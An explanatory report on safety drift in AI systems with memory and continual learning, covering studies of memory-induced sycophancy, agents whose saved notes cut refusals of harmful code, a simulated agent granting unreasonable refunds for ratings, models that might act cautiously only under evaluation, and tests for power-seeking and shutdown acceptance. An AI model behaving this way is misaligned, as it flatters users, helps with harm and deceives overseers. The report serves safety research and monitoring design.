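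Keeping both notes leaves the model to resolve the conflict every time. Anthropic warns that if two rules in Claude Code's instruction files contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. ChatGPT's older saved memories could also contradict one another, according to a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott.

Recording the task with each request works best here because the two requests didn't actually conflict. The program has to record the task when it writes the note, or go back to the original chat later, because a summary that contains only "be brief" and "explain fully" leaves out which task each request applied to.

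In general, let $S(m, c)$ be the new notes after the program adds correction $c$ to notes $m$. Order makes no difference to the notes if

$$S(S(m,A),B) = S(S(m,B),A)$$

A program can nearly eliminate order effects by keeping the original messages and summarising them together without their dates, much as a developer can average a batch of gradients. But the dates matter if the user has changed their mind.

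Repeated rewriting can also lose detail. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a detail, that detail has a 55% chance of surviving 30 rewrites and a 13% chance of surviving 100. If the program instead starts from the original messages each time, the chance stays at 98%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages don't say whether a new summary starts from the old one.

The running summary that Hwang and colleagues tested made a model clearly worse at predicting a user's choices, but we can't infer from that result how quickly commercial summaries lose detail.

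### How a personal note changes reasoning

A note can be accurate and still influence answers it has nothing to do with. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with 422 questions on topics such as careers, money and ethics. The questions had no single right answer, and three human raters agreed that the answers shouldn't depend on who was asking. They put a short statement about the user, such as their age, job or disability, before each question.

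Another model then labelled each step of the written reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, such as personal feeling or preventing harm. Fang and colleagues compared the sequence of labels with the one from the same question without the statement. In a simple case, the score is 0.5 if two of four steps have different labels.

In all four models, all ten kinds of personal information changed the reasoning more than meaningless additions such as extra spaces, which made no significant difference. The effect sizes, which divide the average change by the normal spread of scores, ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The final answers often still looked reasonable, but human raters found them less helpful and more distracted.

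This is good evidence that a stored fact can affect reasoning in unrelated conversations. Some of the change may have been appropriate, though. The researchers further checked that the personal information was irrelevant to each question, but they kept cases where the raters' average confidence was only a little above 0.58. They also tested single questions with one statement each, so the results don't show whether the effect grows as notes accumulate.

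Extra training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The average score fell from 0.242 to 0.204 for Qwen3-4B with DPO, and from 0.309 to 0.186 for Gemma 2 2B with reinforcement learning. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test also fell by about five points. A developer who chose notes to avoid the side effects of training would therefore have to accept some of them to get this reduction.

### Why notes can make a model more agreeable

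OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested for this effect in newer models. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view about science, medicine or a moral question. Three commercial systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, turned the conversations into notes. A model then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject.

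The researchers looked at questions that the model had answered correctly without any context, and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
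| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes did far more harm than the conversations they came from, partly because they often recorded the user's claim without the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when it had disagreed. Zep kept more of the assistant's side, and disagreement lowered its rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

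Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that included both sides. The rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of remembering facts. In another experiment, changing the length of the summaries had no consistent effect. A note's omissions therefore seem to matter more than its length. The researchers tested only one round of summarising, however, and expect the summaries to get worse as contradictory claims build up.

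Across the memory systems, showing the notes as earlier conversation instead of stored memories reduced the average rate on moral questions from 31.2% to 20.0%. The model may treat a stored memory as guidance on how to answer.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because every conversation contained a planned mistake. But similar problems can arise without one. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where a note describes the user as an expert and the model then repeats the user's mistaken opinion. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a model may rely on an old belief or decision when the task requires current information.

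### When experience makes an agent less safe

Some agents write notes about their own work as well as about users. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and save the strategies that helped. They then gave it requests for harmful code. With the notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4%, and complied with 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the rest. Testing the model without its notes before release would have missed this drop in refusals.

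The weights hadn't changed, so the text in the prompt must have caused the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether particular strategies were to blame or whether any long text about solving coding problems would have had a similar effect.

Shao and colleagues recovered part of the loss by telling the agent that the notes were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. Refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful compliance fell to 13.1%.

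They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. According to the researchers, the agent learned from this that refunds lead to good ratings. A single note can affect the next decision at full strength, whereas retraining on one correction usually changes the weights only slightly. This was one simulated run, and deleting the refund note would have tested the explanation more directly.

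Sincere feedback can produce bad notes. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who confirms that caffeine relieves headaches. An agent may save this and later treat it as general advice. An attacker can also plant a false note, which can affect every later session that loads it.

A harmful note does less damage if it is private, because it affects only one account. Shared notes need more protection. According to GitHub, Copilot checks stored facts against the current code before using them and deletes notes that go unused for 28 days. The check works well for claims about code, but there may be no source for checking a note about refunds. The time limit also does little about a harmful note that the agent keeps using.

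### Can drift in a long conversation be reversed?

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that drift can slow down but never reverse while a conversation continues. Yao uses "drift" for replies that depend less and less on the user's current message and more on earlier exchanges. The argument has four premises:

1. The model interprets each message partly by making inferences from the earlier conversation.
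2. Its replies contain these inferences and stay in the context, where they influence later replies.
3. A correction adds new text but doesn't remove the reply it corrects.
4. Users don't correct every mistake.

The premises make it plausible that an old mistake can continue to influence a model, but they don't show that a correction can't outweigh the mistake. Yao also accepts that corrections can reduce drift in its earlier stages, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that drift never reverses. In the final stage, according to Yao, the model may even treat a correction as support for what it was already doing.

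Experiments by Bensal and colleagues partly test explicit correction. In one version of their conversations, the user accepted the assistant's objection and withdrew the mistaken view. When the model saw the full conversation, the rate on moral questions was only 0.9%, even though the mistake was still in its context. That is about the same as GPT-5.2's rate without any conversation, and compares with 5.3% when the user didn't back down. With Mem0's notes, the retraction reduced the rate from 42.1% to 6.9%, so some influence may have remained.

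This is evidence against the idea that old text always outweighs a correction. But the conversations had at most four turns per speaker, and the users were correcting themselves, not an assistant that had misunderstood them for months. Yao describes the theory as qualitative and says controlled experiments haven't tested it.

Deletion undermines the third premise because it removes the old text instead of adding to it. But deletion works only if it removes every copy. Someone who deletes a ChatGPT memory but keeps the chat it came from may leave the same information available.

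Yao's claim excludes resets, and a complete reset does restore the original model when the weights are fixed. A partial reset may not last. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it back on, the system may create new notes from the old chats. Claude has a reset option that permanently deletes all its notes.

Claude Code can compress long conversations, and an instruction given only in the chat may be lost. Compression could remove an old mistake, but it could also remove the user's correction and keep the mistake.

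The claim that drift can never reverse is therefore too strong, though corrections may well have some lasting effect in long conversations. To test this, researchers could make three copies of a conversation that has already drifted. They could correct the model in one, delete the misleading replies from another and let the third continue, then ask the same questions in all three.

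## Detecting drift and controlling updates

A safety test applies to the version of the model that was tested. If a developer freezes the weights, then tests and releases the model, the result holds until the next release. If the model keeps learning after release, users soon have a different model from the one that passed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that a safety test of such a model has a "half-life".

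### Why continual learning undermines safety tests

The Initiative describes how a coding assistant's refusal rate could fall without any attack. Some users respond to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. They are happier if the assistant then helps, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less often, which also benefits people who lie about their jobs. The original test report would still show the old rate.

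If such a model causes harm, investigators may not be able to tell whether the fault came from its original training or later updates. The Initiative doubts that constant testing would solve the problem, because a model that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests. It could learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and behave cautiously only when asked them.

A developer can avoid much of this by testing a frozen checkpoint, which learns nothing from the test, and releasing only that version to users. The Initiative accepts that tests stay valid for models that developers update in separate releases. It also noted in January 2026 that the most advanced models didn't yet learn continually on a large scale.

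Separate releases can still be frequent, as with Composer's five-hour cycle. But Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the tests before each release, which include Cursor's own CursorBench, cover refusals. Small steps may even make models safer. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that releasing a series of slightly better models offers a safety opportunity that rare, large upgrades don't.

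Frequent tests of frozen checkpoints therefore restore most of what continual learning takes away from a shared model, but they are much less practical when each user has a separate adapter. Running a 2,200-prompt test on a shared model with five releases a day takes 11,000 replies a day, while running it for a million users whose adapters each change once a day takes 2.2 billion.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose another approach for such systems. Before release, evaluators would let many copies learn from different simulated users, pausing at intervals to test each one. They would then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a real user's copy will change.

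The proposal is sensible but untested, and Pacchiardi and colleagues explain why it might fail. Tiny differences between two copies may grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. The copies may also settle into different patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulation never reaches. A single simulated run could reveal that a system can go wrong, but simulation can't rule this out, however many runs go well.

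### Measuring drift against a fixed version

To measure drift, a developer needs a fixed set of questions that never appear in training, and has to ask them under the same conditions each time. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write the change caused by one update as

$$\Delta r_t = r(S_{t+1}; J^*, E^*) - r(S_t; J^*, E^*)$$

Here $S_t$ is the version before the update, and $r$ is a measured risk such as the harmful compliance rate. The stars mean that the judge $J^*$ and the test conditions $E^*$ stay the same. The changes over many updates add up to the total change since the first version, which the developer can also measure directly. Comparisons with the previous version are still useful for finding sudden faults.

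A new judge can make an unchanged model look safer or more dangerous. If measured harmful compliance falls from 9% to 6% after the developer switches judges, the new judge may just be more lenient. Gong and colleagues recommend scoring saved versions of the model with both judges. A failure found with new questions may also have been present all along, so the developer should put those questions to the old versions too.

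Each trait needs its own score, because an average can hide a large drop in one trait. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first tried a broad test on a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice. The model's average score over seven traits fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, but its score for turning down power and resources it didn't need fell by about 18 points.

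Kaplan is only partly right that the judge's errors cancel out when it judges both versions of the model, and that it therefore doesn't have to be more capable than the model. If a judge misses a fifth of harmful replies, a rise in the harmful reply rate from 5% to 7% looks like a rise from 4% to 5.6%. The direction is right, but the change looks smaller and is harder to detect.

### How many test prompts are enough

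Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in harmful compliance from $p_1$ to $p_2$. If each version answers $n$ independent prompts once, the number needed per version is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.1126 / 0.0004$, or about 2,200 prompts per version.

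Now suppose that each of ten updates raises harmful compliance by half a point, from 5% to 10% in total. The table shows how often tests of different sizes would detect three changes:

| Prompts per version | One update, 5% to 5.5% | One update, 5% to 7% | All ten updates together, 5% to 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 240 | 4% | 15% | 55% |
| 500 | 5% | 27% | 85% |
| 2,200 | 11% | 80% | over 99% |

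If the developer uses 240 prompts and compares each version only with the previous one, all ten updates will pass about two times in three. An alarm wouldn't help much, since it would probably disappear when the developer repeated the test. Detecting a single half-point rise with 80% power takes about 31,000 prompts per version. Comparing the tenth update with the first release requires far fewer, since 2,200 prompts will almost certainly reveal a doubling.

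Frequent tests also produce false alarms. At the 5% significance level, an unchanged model appears to have worsened in 2.5% of tests. With five releases a day, that is one false alarm every eight days, so the developer should confirm an alarm with fresh prompts before discarding an update.

Different wordings of the same question don't count as independent prompts. In Kaplan's experiments, the similarity between answers to reworded questions increased the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three. At worst, a developer who used rewordings would need about 6,600 replies per version instead of 2,200. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question can recover some of the lost precision.

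### Kaplan's test of disposition

Kaplan designed the full test to measure both drift and the test's own precision. It looks for changes in *disposition*, meaning a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Thirty questions test whether the model would seek more resources or power than its task needs, and another 30 test whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. A separate model classifies the replies.

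Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all across versions. The main comparisons use the version trained only on correct answers as the baseline, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Each version answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers had to be noise. On the questions about resources and power, this difference looked statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions, about as many as chance would produce. The classifier caused only 2–16% of the variability in the main comparisons on these questions, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. A developer who wants more precision should therefore add questions before paying for a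 better classifier.

With 30 questions, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest change it could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points.

#### Reasoning can hide drift

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Llama has no such mode. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model turned down unneeded resources or power:

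| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen seemed unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the same weights scored 30 points lower. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, reduced the measured drift from 20.9 to 4.7 points. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler may also have hidden some of the drift, but less.

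Bad reasoning preceded a good answer in under 2% of replies, so as far as Kaplan could tell, Qwen wasn't planning to misbehave and then covering it up. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. An operator who switches off reasoning to save money may be using a model that nobody has tested in that mode.

Kaplan's matched baseline leaves out some drift that matters to a product. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen without reasoning and by 19 points in Llama. Kaplan didn't plan these comparisons in advance, but they agree with earlier studies of harmless fine-tuning. A developer should compare the updated model with the matched baseline to find out what caused a change, and with the original model to measure the total change.

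The experiment used two small models and, in most cases, one training run per dose. The training data was deliberately harmful, not a stream of user corrections. Reasoning may hide more or less drift in larger models. The questions looked like tests, so a model that deliberately behaves well during tests could have passed.

#### Looking inside the model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that developers will one day be able to monitor the mechanisms behind refusal directly. If developers had identified 50 internal features that implement refusal, for example, they could check those features after every update instead of sampling a huge range of prompts.

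Kaplan's results partly support this. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking in Qwen moved 71% as far as it did when all of them were, although the answers Qwen gave after reasoning hardly changed. But fine-tuning on correct advice had already moved the measure about twice as far as the harmful answers then did, without making the model seek more power. The refusal directions also rotated in both safer and more dangerous models. Together, these results suggest treating internal changes as a reason to run more tests, not as proof that a model is safe or unsafe.

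### What each control catches and misses

**Testing before release** catches large losses of safety, even when every training example was harmless. It misses whatever the tests don't cover, such as sycophancy in the GPT-4o launch. Developers can also weaken a test by retrying until an update passes. If a test has an 80% chance of stopping a bad update, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five slightly different versions will pass. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever proposes an update shouldn't be able to approve it. Some test questions should also stay hidden from the people who train the model.

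**Staged release** gives the new version to a small share of users first, which can reveal faults that appear only in real use. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, and a fault causes serious harm in one of every 10,000. A release to 1% of users for one day has a 63% chance of producing at least one case. Over five hours, the chance is 19%, and somebody still has to notice the case. Staged release also misses harm that develops slowly and faults that users like.

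**Rollback** restores an earlier checkpoint. It works best against a sudden fault that the developer notices quickly. If update 30 caused the fault and the developer notices after update 40, restoring version 29 also removes ten later updates that may have been good. After slow drift, there may be no obvious version to restore. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest an automatic "circuit-breaker" that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor detects trouble, but this depends on how well the monitor works.

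Restoring the weights doesn't remove the feedback that users gave to the faulty version, and training on that feedback could bring the fault back. Gong and colleagues recommend checking whether the fault returns once learning resumes. They also point out that other systems may have inherited it, for example if a developer trained them on the faulty model's outputs.

**Update logs** help developers trace faults by recording which data went into each update, how the new version scored and who approved it. If one of 40 updates caused a sudden change, developers can find it in at most six tests by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range. Logs are less useful when many updates each contributed a little. Developers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a log, so they should retrain without the suspect data and see whether the fault disappears.

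**Training in several orders** shows whether a result depends on the sequence of corrections. If a quarter of all possible orders lead to an unsafe model, four random orders have a 68% chance of including at least one unsafe order, and eight have a 90% chance. The method requires several times as much training. It also can't show how users would have responded to models trained in the other orders, or reveal a bias in the corrections themselves, because every order contains the same corrections.

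**Clean retraining** starts again from an early, well-tested version and trains it on all the corrections that the developer still trusts. This removes drift accumulated in the weights and lets the developer leave out bad data and outdated preferences. But if users have consistently rewarded flattery, the new model will learn to flatter them too. The new model needs the full set of safety tests and some protection for its refusals, such as replay or output matching.

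These controls all require the developer to keep old versions and be able to inspect what changed. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues that researchers should steer companies towards systems that store what they learn as readable text and let people undo updates. Such systems would make logs and rollback more useful.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers only "high-risk" AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (a feedback loop, in the Act's terms). For example, a hiring system might recommend few older applicants and then learn from a record of hires that contains few older people.

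The article also requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data. These duties cover several failures that continual learning can cause, but the article sets no limit on drift and doesn't specify how often developers must test. The Act's explanatory Recital 155 adds that monitoring after release should help developers address the risks of systems that continue to learn.

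As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into products from August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. According to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. Those standards could turn the general wording of Article 15 into specific tests.

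The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, it can get certain future changes authorised in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. The FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

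For example, a plan for a program that finds fractures in X-rays could allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. If a new version finds only 93%, the manufacturer has to keep the old one. Because the minimum is fixed, it also prevents small losses over many updates from adding up to a score below 95%.

Such a plan suits changes that a manufacturer can describe beforehand, but it is harder to write for a system that could learn almost anything from its users. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Vokinger and colleagues, who argue that medical devices that keep learning need monitoring after approval and standard tests while they learn.

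Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's procedure would normally apply to a general chatbot or a coding agent such as Composer, so their developers mostly decide for themselves how much to test each update.
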